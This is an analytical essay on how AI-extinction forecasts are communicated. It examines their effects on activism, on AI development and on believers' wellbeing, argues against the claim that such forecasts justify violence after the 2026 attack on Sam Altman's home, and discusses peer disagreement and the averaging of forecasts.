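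The essay's other evidence is weaker. It contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which about 300 people attended in London in February 2026, with a petition that collected over 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The essay also says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%. Both cite polling by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, so it would be unwise to rely on either trend.

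A gentle tone may not help. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field trial in which researchers showed climate messages to 350,000 people. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told them what to do got more engagement, as did images of floods close to home. If this carries over to AI, campaigners should urgently tell people what to do and describe the harm concretely, which they can do without saying that doom is nearly certain.

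ControlAI now tries to reach a mass audience too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that got 1.8 million views, though that figure doesn't show how many viewers were convinced. The newspaper calls such videos a change of strategy for a movement whose wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade trying to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

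In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues against a mass movement because a clumsy one could lose the field its two assets, its credibility as a source of expertise and a public that already favours regulation. He says a movement needs a simple, fixed demand, but useful AI policy keeps changing. If campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would be unworkable today. More popular causes could also take over the movement, and opponents would use its most radical members to discredit the moderates. He accepts that a movement's radical wing can help its moderates (the radical flank effect), but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate, which he thinks unlikely if the same donors fund both.

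McCoy answers that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and organised groups will shape what it does. Transformer adds that existential risk already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so it may need allies to get onto the agenda. Such an alliance might not hold together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little in common between striking Hollywood writers, people protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests that they could unite against the concentration of power and wealth in a tiny elite. Leicht and McCoy disagree about almost everything here, but neither thinks that arguments about losing control of AI can sustain a mass movement by themselves.

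### Warnings that attract builders

Saying that superintelligence is close and immensely powerful also advertises it. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who warned about AI for two decades helped start the race they feared.

His history begins with DeepMind, whose first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the same circle, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment. Transformer also says that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick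 Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the danger, partly motivated OpenAI's founding. According to Landau-Taylor, some leading doomers now regret helping to launch these companies.

He also claims they had fair warning. He recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might speed up the research they feared. Both said this was entirely plausible, and neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. This is one person's memory of private conversations, though he was an active member of LessWrong at the time.

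The investments and meetings are good evidence that the warnings had influence, but weaker evidence that they sped up AI, because that depends on what would have happened without the warnings. DeepMind's founder might have found other investors, or another company might have done similar work a year or two later. We can't determine from Landau-Taylor's account how much the warnings sped up AI.

Extreme forecasts attract builders by claiming that superintelligence will be powerful and arrive soon. An ambitious founder who hears that it will arrive within three years, cure every disease and carry a 5% risk of disaster may well want to build it first, but has less reason to if told that it will almost certainly kill its makers. Quoting a lower probability of doom therefore does nothing to prevent acceleration, and might make it worse. Campaigners would instead have to say less about how soon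 superintelligence will arrive and how powerful it will be, which they can hardly do while explaining why the danger is urgent, and the companies have already heard those claims anyway.

Landau-Taylor is mainly concerned about governments, which may not yet have fully absorbed the idea that AI is the key to the future. He predicts that if campaigners convince the US government of this, it will fund and organise AI research for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. This part of his essay provoked a long argument on LessWrong.

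In that discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter wished the movement had been less afraid of the military ten years earlier. The commenter argued that soldiers are more used to thinking about adversaries than software entrepreneurs are, and don't share their habit of moving fast and breaking things, but admitted that it could go either way. Another thought that a government worried about AI could speed up safety research far more than it could speed up AI itself. This commenter put the world's spending at $100 million on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so an extra $1 billion would multiply the safety budget by eleven but increase the other by only 0.5%. This argument assumes that the government would care about safety as well as power, which Landau-Taylor doubts.

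He also thinks there is little point in slowing AI down. He says American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years would leave a less competent government in charge when superintelligence arrives. If he is right, the warnings do harm and bring almost no benefit. Several critics replied that most people who want a delay want it for technical alignment research, which accumulates however competent the government is, though one of them doubted that even a hundred years would be enough. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone replying to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argued more simply that if AI is really dangerous, smaller accidents will probably come first, and slower progress would leave more time to learn from them.

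### How a group can talk itself upwards

Leahy and Alfour worried that silence makes high estimates look rarer than they are. High estimates can also look more common than they are if the people who hold them do most of the talking. Suppose five colleagues have independent impressions of the risk of 10%, 10%, 30%, 70% and 80%, an average of 40%. Only the last two speak up, and everyone then moves halfway towards the average of what they have heard, which is 75%. The group's new average is 57.5%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. It was reasonable for them to give weight to other people's opinions, but they mistook the opinions of two people for the group's.

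Elmore describes a different kind of upward drift in her own forecast. In 2023 she put the chance of the worst outcomes at 20–40%. She later put it at about 60%, and attributes the rise partly to events but mainly to having felt scared and powerless about AI every day in between. She suspects that politics has pushed other people's estimates higher still. Many in the field have libertarian instincts and dislike restricting technology, so they may need to believe AI is uniquely deadly before they can justify interfering with it.

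Someone who had spent several years around AI safety outside the San Francisco Bay Area said this didn't match their experience. They very commonly heard people say that even a risk of 1%, 5% or 10% justifies taking AI very seriously. Another participant had seen plenty of people defend a far stronger claim than they needed to. All of this rests on personal impressions, so it can't show how common the problem is.

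Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried more broadly that groups trying to do good often pick a virtue that goes along with good results, then display it so eagerly that it no longer does. He thought AI safety circles had already done this with pessimism, and people who want AI to go faster had done it with optimism. He was especially concerned about activists who consider alignment so hard that any progress on it looks like false comfort. He thought they might end up opposing the most useful research, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power.

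Ngo's critics thought he had offered a false choice, since a movement can adopt the activists' true beliefs and reject their false ones. One critic reversed his story, imagining a technical culture that makes steady progress on its favourite problems but finishes too late, or that speeds up the AI companies by supplying them with talent. Ngo's employer also gave him an interest in the question, which he declared after a reader asked. Social pressure can work in both directions, and people who work at an AI company presumably feel some pressure to think that their work is safe.

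Landau-Taylor says that the movement's best thinkers hold that superintelligence might come soon, while many of their followers confidently predict a date. He compares the movement to early Christianity, whose apostles said that nobody could know the day of Christ's return, although many ordinary believers expected to live to see it. He gives no figures and concedes that the pattern has no bearing on whether the prediction is true.

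In the limited data from the Harvard survey, people who knew more about the subject before the event did not give significantly higher estimates, so there was no sign in that audience that familiarity alone raises estimates. But a single hour made people more confident, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that attendees may have felt some pressure to report more alarm after such a talk, even though they answered anonymously.

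Transformer reports that when a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, their main complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. Agreement within an insular group is weak evidence because its members have mostly heard the same arguments from the same people. This is a good reason to give less weight to how many of them accept an alarming forecast, but it doesn't show that any of their arguments is wrong.

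### Despair and drastic decisions

Fear can do harm as well as distort judgement. Elmore says thinking about AI every day makes it easy to become convinced that doom is near, and she wonders how people who have felt that fear for longer than she has could have avoided this. She thinks exaggerated urgency might make people work a little harder for a while but leads to burnout. Ngo thinks people do better research when they find the problem exciting, and that groups easily fall into a gloom they can't sustain.

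"Death with dignity" is an obvious case to worry about, because it told people who had spent years working on the problem that survival was unattainable. A reader who describes despair after such a post is giving real evidence about their own experience. Showing that the post caused the despair, or that many readers felt the same, would require comparing readers' wellbeing before and after, or comparing them with similar people who never saw it. Otherwise we can't separate the post's effect from that of already believing the forecast, or from the temperament of people drawn to frightening subjects.

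Polling of the general public, however, suggests that most people can hold a grim forecast without much distress. In the survey that *Effective AI Outreach* quotes, 72% of American adults said they worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Since 22% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, more than half of that group can't have been worrying a lot. The same may not be true of people who read and talk about AI all day, and a national poll would include too few of them to tell.

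Drastic decisions aren't always harmful. Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades when he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article, and he now runs a nonprofit about the danger. The article seems to have changed his life, but it gave him something to do rather than driving him to despair. The worrying decisions are those that only make sense if the forecast comes true. Someone who drops out of university or spends their pension because they expect the world to end in three years will be badly off if it doesn't. A forecaster who puts the chance of disaster by then at 70% still accepts a 30% chance that the listener will need the pension, and would do well to say so.

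None of this justifies hiding a forecast from adults who want to know it. Doctors give patients bad news, and good ones also say how sure they are and what the patient can still do. Elmore similarly advises people to plan around when they can intervene rather than around a single date of doom. She points out that AI threatens many harms, which will arrive at different speeds, and that people could undo some of them.

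### What restraint asks for, and when it hides something

In practice, restraint mostly means saying more about a forecast, by giving a range instead of a single number, stating the conditions and explaining the reasons. Someone whose forecast is 90% could tell a senator: "I think it's likely, perhaps 70 to 95%, if the companies carry on as they are. Most researchers give much lower figures. I'm worried because nobody knows how to control a system that is smarter than its makers. You can think I'm far too gloomy and still support this bill." This statement takes about twenty seconds and hides nothing, and both Soares and Elmore could probably accept it.

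But a speaker can also use each of these tools to hide a view. "Estimates run from 1% to 90%" is true but misleading if the speaker believes the 90% and doesn't say so. "This could go badly if we're careless" is also true but misleading if the speaker fully expects carelessness. Sherman can campaign about data centres without misleading anyone, because he tells people that extinction is his main concern.

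Leicht's own recommendation comes closer to concealment. He wants narrow groups that speak for young people, workers or artists rather than one broad movement, partly because a scandal in one of them would do less damage to AI safety organisations if the public didn't see it as an AI safety group. This is honest if the groups voice their members' own concerns, as he intends. But if donors set up a group because they fear extinction and don't say so, they are hiding who wants the law it campaigns for and why.

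They would also risk discrediting genuine opposition, which is what worries Leicht most. He credits popular opposition with helping to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, when 99 senators voted to strike it down. He thinks the opposition succeeded because it was plainly genuine. He says Trump administration officials already watch where AI safety money goes, and once they trace one campaign to its donors, they may dismiss the next one even if nobody paid for it.

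## The view that predicting extinction commits a person to violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a man on suspicion of attempted murder and arson. Press reports such as Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) described the suspect as a 20-year-old "AI doomer". Within days, critics of the AI safety community were arguing that such attacks follow logically from its beliefs, because if AI is about to kill everyone, almost any act that might stop it is justified. They concluded that people who predict extinction must be either dangerous or insincere.

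The fullest version of this argument is The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* (2026). The article accepts that the movement's leaders sound sincere when they condemn the attack, but claims that their beliefs leave them in a logical trap. It says that most of them are utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, so they must think that a greater harm justifies a more extreme response. Even a modest chance of extinction would then justify extreme measures, and the article asks what believers will do if democracy proves too slow.

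*Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects blunter versions of the same argument from social media. One user wrote that if Altman will probably cause human extinction, assassinating him is clearly justified, and that it is incoherent to say otherwise. Another told worried people to have the courage of their convictions or be quiet. A third wrote that they would rather look like a dangerous radical than a "feckless and insincere grifter", especially if they believed the world was ending soon and it was their job to stop it.

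The argument needs at least four premises:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless something stops it.
2. Preventing this matters more than almost anything else.
3. Violence against the people or companies building AI would make it less likely.
4. People should do whatever has the best expected result, even if that means killing somebody.

Someone who predicts extinction accepts the first premise and usually the second. Neither concerns whether violence works or is permissible, so a believer can consistently reject either of the other two. The argument also can't show that the forecast is wrong. Replying to the critics in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky mocks the idea that a claim about the world must be false because somebody might use it to justify violence.

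### Stakes multiply harm as well as benefit

The expected benefit of an act is the change it makes to the risk, multiplied by what is at stake. With about eight billion people alive:

expected lives saved = (risk without the act − risk with the act) × 8 billion

Suppose an attack makes politicians less willing to listen to people who warn about AI, and this raises the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that means 80,000 more expected deaths, and the harm from misjudging an attack's effects grows with the number of lives at stake.

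A high p(doom) doesn't change whether an attack would raise or lower the risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 95% has more of it to remove than someone who puts it at 5%, but an attack helps only if it removes some of it. Yudkowsky compares the situation to that of a parent whose child may have terminal cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies won't cure the child.

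A reader replied that nobody contemplating an attack would recognise themselves in this comparison, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman does have some influence on AI. The reader suggested instead someone who bombs nuclear power plants to end cancer. That comparison is better because the target has some connection with the harm, and the attacker overestimates what the attack would achieve.

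### Why an attack would not stop AI

Yudkowsky argues that a ban on superintelligence works only if it holds everywhere. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, researchers could build superintelligence there, and it would kill people in every other country too. When some politicians asked him about a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a machine could kill them just as easily from abroad. They later added a ban on exporting data-centre chips to countries without similar laws.

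He also argues that nobody in the industry is indispensable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down tomorrow, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia can't make enough to meet demand. And if the researcher about to make the next advance died, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

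In Yudkowsky's view, AI differs from many other causes because partial success would save no one. A campaigner who stops one coal-fired power station has prevented some carbon emissions, even if every other station stays open. But he thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly.

But one reader pointed out that if the leading company shut down, the delay might give the world months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. By the arithmetic above, even a tiny reduction in risk would save many lives in expectation. So Yudkowsky has to show that an attack would do more harm than good, not just that it would achieve little.

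Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking so is that a ban needs governments to agree and the public to support them, and violence frightens both away. A reader added that attacks would probably weaken the safety teams inside AI companies. Yudkowsky also points to opponents of regulation who taunt worried people for not being violent. He says that if these opponents thought violence would slow AI down, they would fear it rather than encourage it. This is weak evidence, since people also post taunts to get attention or make a joke. Another reader told him that one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay.

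### Whether political violence works

Yudkowsky says that statistics show nonviolent movements to be more successful, especially in states with functioning police, but he doesn't cite any. The best-known figures come from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth think this is because more people will join a peaceful campaign, a government that attacks peaceful protesters loses support, and soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides when nobody is trying to kill them. They also cite Max Abrahms's finding that terrorists achieved their policy goals only 7% of the time.

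Both methods have succeeded less often since 2010. According to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, only 8% of violent revolutions and fewer than 34% of nonviolent ones have succeeded in that time. Nonviolent campaigns used to succeed roughly twice as often as violent ones and now succeed about four times as often. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, attributes the decline in nonviolent success partly to governments learning how to respond and partly to changes in the movements themselves.

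These numbers don't transfer easily to AI. The original study covered 323 campaigns, all of which, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), aimed to overthrow a government or liberate territory. None sought a law about a technology. Stephan and Chenoweth also counted only organised campaigns that lasted for some time, so their data wouldn't include one person with a petrol bomb. The terrorists Abrahms studied are a closer match, though they too belonged to groups.

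Readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also raised the problem of selection bias. One argued that peaceful revolutionaries are happy to be remembered as peaceful, while successful violent ones hide or justify what they did once they control the history books. Governments, too, have an interest in telling people that violence never works. The same reader expected few researchers to want to write a paper finding that violent protest works, and few reviewers to approve it. The reader's examples were the American revolutionaries, the founders of the Soviet Union, and the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings, some of whose members later got good university jobs.

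The Weathermen are a poor example, as another reader said, because the question is whether the group achieved its aims, not whether its members had good careers. The revolutions are better examples, but they show only that violence sometimes succeeds, which a 26% success rate already implies. Concealment could still distort the comparison, because successful campaigns that hid their violence would be counted as peaceful. An armed insurgency large enough to bring down a government is hard to hide, so this probably matters less for the main comparison than for assessing small amounts of violence alongside a mostly peaceful movement.

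Violence will also look less effective than it is if movements take up arms mainly when they are already losing. Levine, in his notes on the book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, says that the advantage of nonviolence remains when other factors are held constant. This partly addresses the problem, but researchers can only hold constant what they have measured.

The best evidence that extremism can help a cause comes from experiments on the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The first group held marches and teach-ins in some versions and used radical tactics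 in others. In the climate experiment, for example, the radical group's members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

The radical tactics made the moderate group more popular. In the climate experiment, its average support rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, apparently because it looked reasonable by comparison. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group that used radical tactics fell by 0.95 points, while support for the moderates rose by only 0.24. A radical agenda had much less effect on the moderates than radical tactics did, and support for the movement's broader aims didn't change.

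The experiments give little support to the idea that an attack on Altman would help moderate AI campaigners. Participants read about two separate groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues say probably encouraged a contrast between them. They expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the radicals and the moderates belong together. The Dossier tried to do this after the attack by blaming the whole movement. The participants also read about vandalism and stone-throwing by imaginary groups, which are very different from an alleged attempt to murder a real person at home.

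Evidence from real campaigns counts against this view. According to PeaceWorker's summary, a 2015 study by Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared nonviolent campaigns with and without an armed wing and found that adding violence generally didn't help.

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier. This reader was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. The reader knew of no decent direct evidence on movements that mix the two, and guessed that a purely nonviolent movement would do best. Others thought these figures were too confident given how weak the research is. The research gives good reason to expect that an attack wouldn't help, but somewhat less reason to believe it would do harm.

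### Why the practical reply is not enough

Believing that violence probably backfires is a good reason not to use it, but this doesn't restrain the people most likely to attack someone, who think violence would help. They may be wrong about that, but they are doing the same calculation as everyone else. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that any act, including killing, is legitimate if it really lowers p(doom), and complained that Yudkowsky hadn't said when violence would become worthwhile. The reader added that this didn't make violence the right answer now, but someone with the same principle and a slightly different estimate could decide that violence is already justified.

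For this reason Mowshowitz says that political violence is ineffective and would be immoral even if it worked. He also defends people who say only that it wouldn't work. He says nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong, so they concentrate on the less obvious point. That is a fair defence of their motives, but another reader noticed that long arguments about why terrorism fails make many people uneasy, because they expected the speaker just to say that it is wrong. When people asked Yudkowsky whether he would approve of terrorism if it were practical, he replied that he had never said so and linked to his older essay on why ends don't justify means among humans.

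There is also a mathematical reason to want a firm rule. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, one person who is too optimistic is enough to make it happen.

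Write *V* for the true value of the action, which is negative, *N* for the number of people, and *F*(*x*) for the probability that a person's error is no greater than *x*. One person wrongly judges the action to be good with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is:

P = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One person makes the mistake about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five people makes it is 58%. If the true value is −3, only about one person in 740 would misjudge the action, but the chance that at least one of a thousand people does is still about 74%.

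Many thousands of people have heard that AI may kill everyone. If each of them decides privately whether violence would help, the person who acts will be whoever thinks most favourably of it, and that person is very likely to be wrong. People who read the same websites will share some of their errors, so their judgments aren't fully independent, and several people are more likely to go wrong together.

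As remedies, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their reasons, or require a larger expected benefit before acting when many others could act too. In one version of their model, the benefit a person should require rises from 0.54 to 1 when the group grows from two people to four. Few people could calculate this threshold in practice, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose that everyone defer to existing laws and customs where doing so would solve the problem. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." Someone who follows it can believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, say so, and still obey the law against attacking people.

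They point out that consequentialists can accept such a rule too. Rule consequentialists think the right rules are those that would do the most good if people generally accepted them, and a rule against private violence is a strong candidate. So The Dossier is wrong to assume that anyone who cares mainly about outcomes must decide each case by its expected value. People who believe others have a right not to be killed have a more direct reason to reject the attack, and don't need the model.

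The obvious objection is that conformity sometimes protects bad policies. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so under the principle he seemingly should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider vote, including people outside the government, might have supported him, and that we may remember the rebels who were right better than those who were wrong. Leaking also differs from killing in an important way, because Ellsberg gave the public information it could judge for itself, while a killer makes an irreversible decision for everybody else.

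The Dossier asks what believers should do if politics fails. The rule would still apply, so they shouldn't attack anyone. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked much the same question, and someone replied that the failure of a law wouldn't make violence any more effective. Governments treat AI as a military priority, and beating the American and Chinese armed forces would be much harder than winning a vote.

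### Lawful force and lawless states

Some critics say that Yudkowsky has already accepted violence, because he wants states to enforce a ban, by airstrike if necessary. Yudkowsky agrees that his proposal involves force, but argues that lawful force differs from private violence because people can predict and avoid it. The rules come from a short list of authorities, and ordinary people can learn them. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the government won't send armed men after them for the money. Under the treaty he proposes, governments would leave alone anyone who didn't try to build an illegal data centre.

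Nobody can avoid private violence in this way. Altman can't know which strangers are angry with him or what would satisfy them, and if private attacks became normal, other people couldn't know whether they were next. Yudkowsky wants Altman, like everybody else, to fear only the law.

Several readers objected that states can be lawless too. One pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament used force against Charles I. In this reader's view, Parliament was justified because it kept to rules the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state. A reader in Russia found the distinction strange at first. This reader wrote that Russian laws are so broad that everybody breaks some of them, which lets the authorities punish anyone they like, so citizens can't avoid the state's violence by obeying the law.

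This is a good objection to any simple division between states and private people. Yudkowsky partly anticipates it by saying that he is describing a well-functioning state and that even predictable laws can be terribly unjust. His test is whether people can foresee the force and avoid it, and some governments fail it. It doesn't follow that an attacker in San Francisco passes. People there can vote, sue, publish and protest, and a man who decides alone which people to burn in their homes is less accountable than almost any government. The Russian reader recalled that even under a much worse government, many dissidents argued against violence because the regime was better at it than they were.

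The objection is more serious for the treaty. A country that never signed it could learn in advance what would provoke an airstrike and avoid one, but it would have had no say in the rule. Citizens of a lawless state also couldn't rely on its government to enforce the treaty fairly. Bostrom and colleagues raise the related problem that obeying national laws doesn't help when one country's decision affects the whole world, because the country that likes an idea most will go ahead with it. That is a reason to want an international agreement on AI, and also not to let one frightened government decide by itself to bomb another country's data centre.

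### Whether peaceful believers are insincere

We can infer what someone believes from what they do only if we also know what they think would work and what they think is wrong. Critics overlook this in the other half of their dilemma, when they argue that people who predict extinction and stay peaceful can't really believe it. After 1945 many people expected nuclear weapons to eventually destroy the world's cities if every country acquired them. Yudkowsky notes that they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines, because that wouldn't have stopped the weapons from spreading. They worked for international controls instead, and nobody takes this as proof that they weren't afraid.

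It is fair to expect people who sincerely predict extinction to make some sacrifice. One reader thought that people who believe the world is ending should do something more dramatic than change jobs. Another, who works on AI ethics, replied that giving up a much larger salary was already a significant sacrifice. Such sacrifices are reasonable evidence of sincerity. Throwing a petrol bomb would also be evidence of sincerity, but not evidence that the forecast is correct.

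By the same reasoning, many of the people who make this argument would be committed to violence themselves. Some enthusiasts for AI expect it to cure most diseases, so on their view every year of delay means a great many deaths. Mowshowitz reports that a few of them have called anyone who slows AI down a murderer and have threatened violence. Most enthusiasts do neither, and their critics don't accuse them of lying about the cures.

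## Whether it is reasonable to hold a forecast that most experts reject

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 95% has to explain why most AI researchers give far lower figures. Many of those researchers know more about how the systems work, and feeling sure doesn't show which side is mistaken. Philosophers study this problem as peer disagreement. Your epistemic peer on a question is someone as well informed as you are and as good at reasoning about it. Philosophers disagree about how far you should change your mind when you learn that a peer thinks you are wrong.

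### The case for deferring

The philosophers David Christensen and Adam Elga have defended the equal-weight view, on which a peer's opinion deserves as much weight as your own. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a strong version, on which your own conviction should count for no more than any other peer's, and for less than that of someone better informed. Lewis was writing partly for effective altruists, who he thought should defer more often.

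In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed one particular tree at length. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. If they had the same argument about 10,000 trees, he would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by favouring one person's. Adam knows everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so he should say 60% too. Unlike the outsider, Adam has looked at the leaves, but his 80% already includes what he made of them, so he would be counting them twice if he moved the average back towards 80%.

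The argument gets stronger with more people, because independent errors partly cancel. The average of ten independent guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. When the others are better informed, your own judgement adds almost nothing to theirs, which Lewis compares to checking a sundial after reading an atomic clock.

His practical rule is to find the people best placed to answer, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. AI researchers disagree widely about how likely extinction is, so the rule supports neither a 95% forecast nor a confident dismissal.

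People often reply that they have an argument the experts have missed. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics class that minimum wages must destroy jobs. Economists know that argument and remain divided, so the student has probably missed something. If an argument is new, its author can publish it and see whether experts change their minds.

Yudkowsky has had some success by this test. He has published his arguments for two decades, and many more researchers now take the danger seriously, but most of them still give estimates far below his. The test is only fair if the experts have considered the arguments, though, and Field found that many machine-learning researchers barely knew the basic vocabulary. Their estimates would be a better guide if they had studied the arguments properly, but nobody knows what those estimates would be.

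### The case for trusting your own reasoning

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects to the equal-weight view, arguing that the evidence itself still counts. Suppose the leaves and bark do support 80%, and Beatrice has misjudged them. Under the equal-weight view, Adam should say 60%, just as he should if he had been the one who misjudged. It seems odd that reasoning well makes no difference to what he should conclude.

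But Beatrice also thinks she has reasoned well. Lewis suspects that many of his critics are defending people's right to stand firm, not claiming that those who do are more accurate. Accuracy matters more than that right when other people will rely on a forecast, so Lewis's view is stronger when the two sides really are peers.

People who disagree about AI often aren't peers in the sense used in *Epistemic modesty* (2017), which starts from the case of someone who is as intelligent and well informed as you and shares your basic assumptions. Koçak and colleagues traced podcast guests' disagreements mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. They also cite a project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little convergence. People who start from different assumptions can disagree without anyone making a mistake in reasoning. But that gives neither side a reason to think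 its own assumptions are right, and someone with a 95% forecast has to be very sure of theirs.

Yudkowsky made a broader case against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that bad incentives can leave a whole profession wrong even when its members are clever, and that an outsider can sometimes see this. AI may look like an example, because companies make money by building the systems.

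Lewis accepts that expertise has gaps, such as public health experts who know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine. Still, he asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that economists have political biases doesn't help an amateur who has the same biases and knows less economics. Even a badly distorted field's findings can partly reflect the truth, since a drug company finds it easier to produce good results for a drug that works. And if one group of experts is compromised, another may not be. Someone who discounts AI developers' opinions still has to explain why superforecasters, who don't build AI, gave extinction such a low probability.

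He also says that, in his experience, people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong have some big wins but lose most of their bets, like venture capitalists. He recommends lowering your confidence in a consensus when such a person attacks it, without adopting their view. He gives no figures for their track record, so this is only his impression.

Few philosophers accept modesty as strong as Lewis's, so on his view a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. Lewis admits this problem and proposes an exception for the question of modesty itself, though he concedes that the exception is inelegant.

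### One person at 95% and nine at 5%

Suppose ten equally informed people estimate the chance of extinction. One says 95% and the other nine say 5%. The simplest way to combine their answers is the arithmetic mean:

(0.95 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.14, or 14%

Another way is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The natural logarithms of these odds are about +2.94 and −2.94. Averaging them gives:

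(2.94 − 9 × 2.94) / 10 ≈ −2.36

This corresponds to odds of about 0.095 to 1, or a probability of about 9%.

The arithmetic mean is the average forecast you would hear if you repeatedly picked one of the ten people at random. The pessimist has a one in ten chance of being picked, and so contributes 9.5 of the 14 percentage points. The log-odds average treats 95% and 5% as equally strong opinions in opposite directions, so the pessimist cancels out one of the other nine, and the remaining eight lower the result.

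The two methods differ most when somebody is nearly certain. If the pessimist moves from 95% to 99.9999%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, from 14% to 14.5%, but the log-odds average rises from 9% to 22%. If instead one of the other nine forecasters drops from 5% to one in a million, the log-odds average falls to 3% and the arithmetic mean only to 13.5%. The log-odds method therefore works well when people choose extreme numbers with care, but badly when they say 99.9999% to show that they are serious.

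Both calculations give everyone the same weight, which makes sense only if all ten are equally well informed and reached their views independently. If the pessimist deserves as much weight as the other nine combined, both methods give 50%. They also give 50% if the nine all took their 5% from one source, because there are then only two independent opinions. So the weighting of the forecasters matters much more than the choice of average. The arithmetic mean would reach 90% only if the pessimist had 17 times the weight of the other nine combined.

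Deference would also move the majority. Anyone at 5% who accepted equal weighting would have to roughly double or triple their estimate.

### Reporting two numbers

Forecasters can avoid some of this conflict by reporting both their independent impression and their all-things-considered view. Adam could say that his own judgment is that the tree is 80% likely to be an oak, but that he would bet at 60% because Beatrice disagrees. Lewis thinks the independent impression is usually more useful to publish, because others can then do their own averaging. The all-things-considered view is better for making decisions, so someone could argue publicly for 95% while planning their pension around a much lower figure.

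If people report only the second number, the group counts some opinions more than once. In Lewis's example a third person, Charlie, also thinks 40%, so the three independent impressions average 53%. But if Beatrice has moved to 60% and reports only that, the average becomes 60%, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times.

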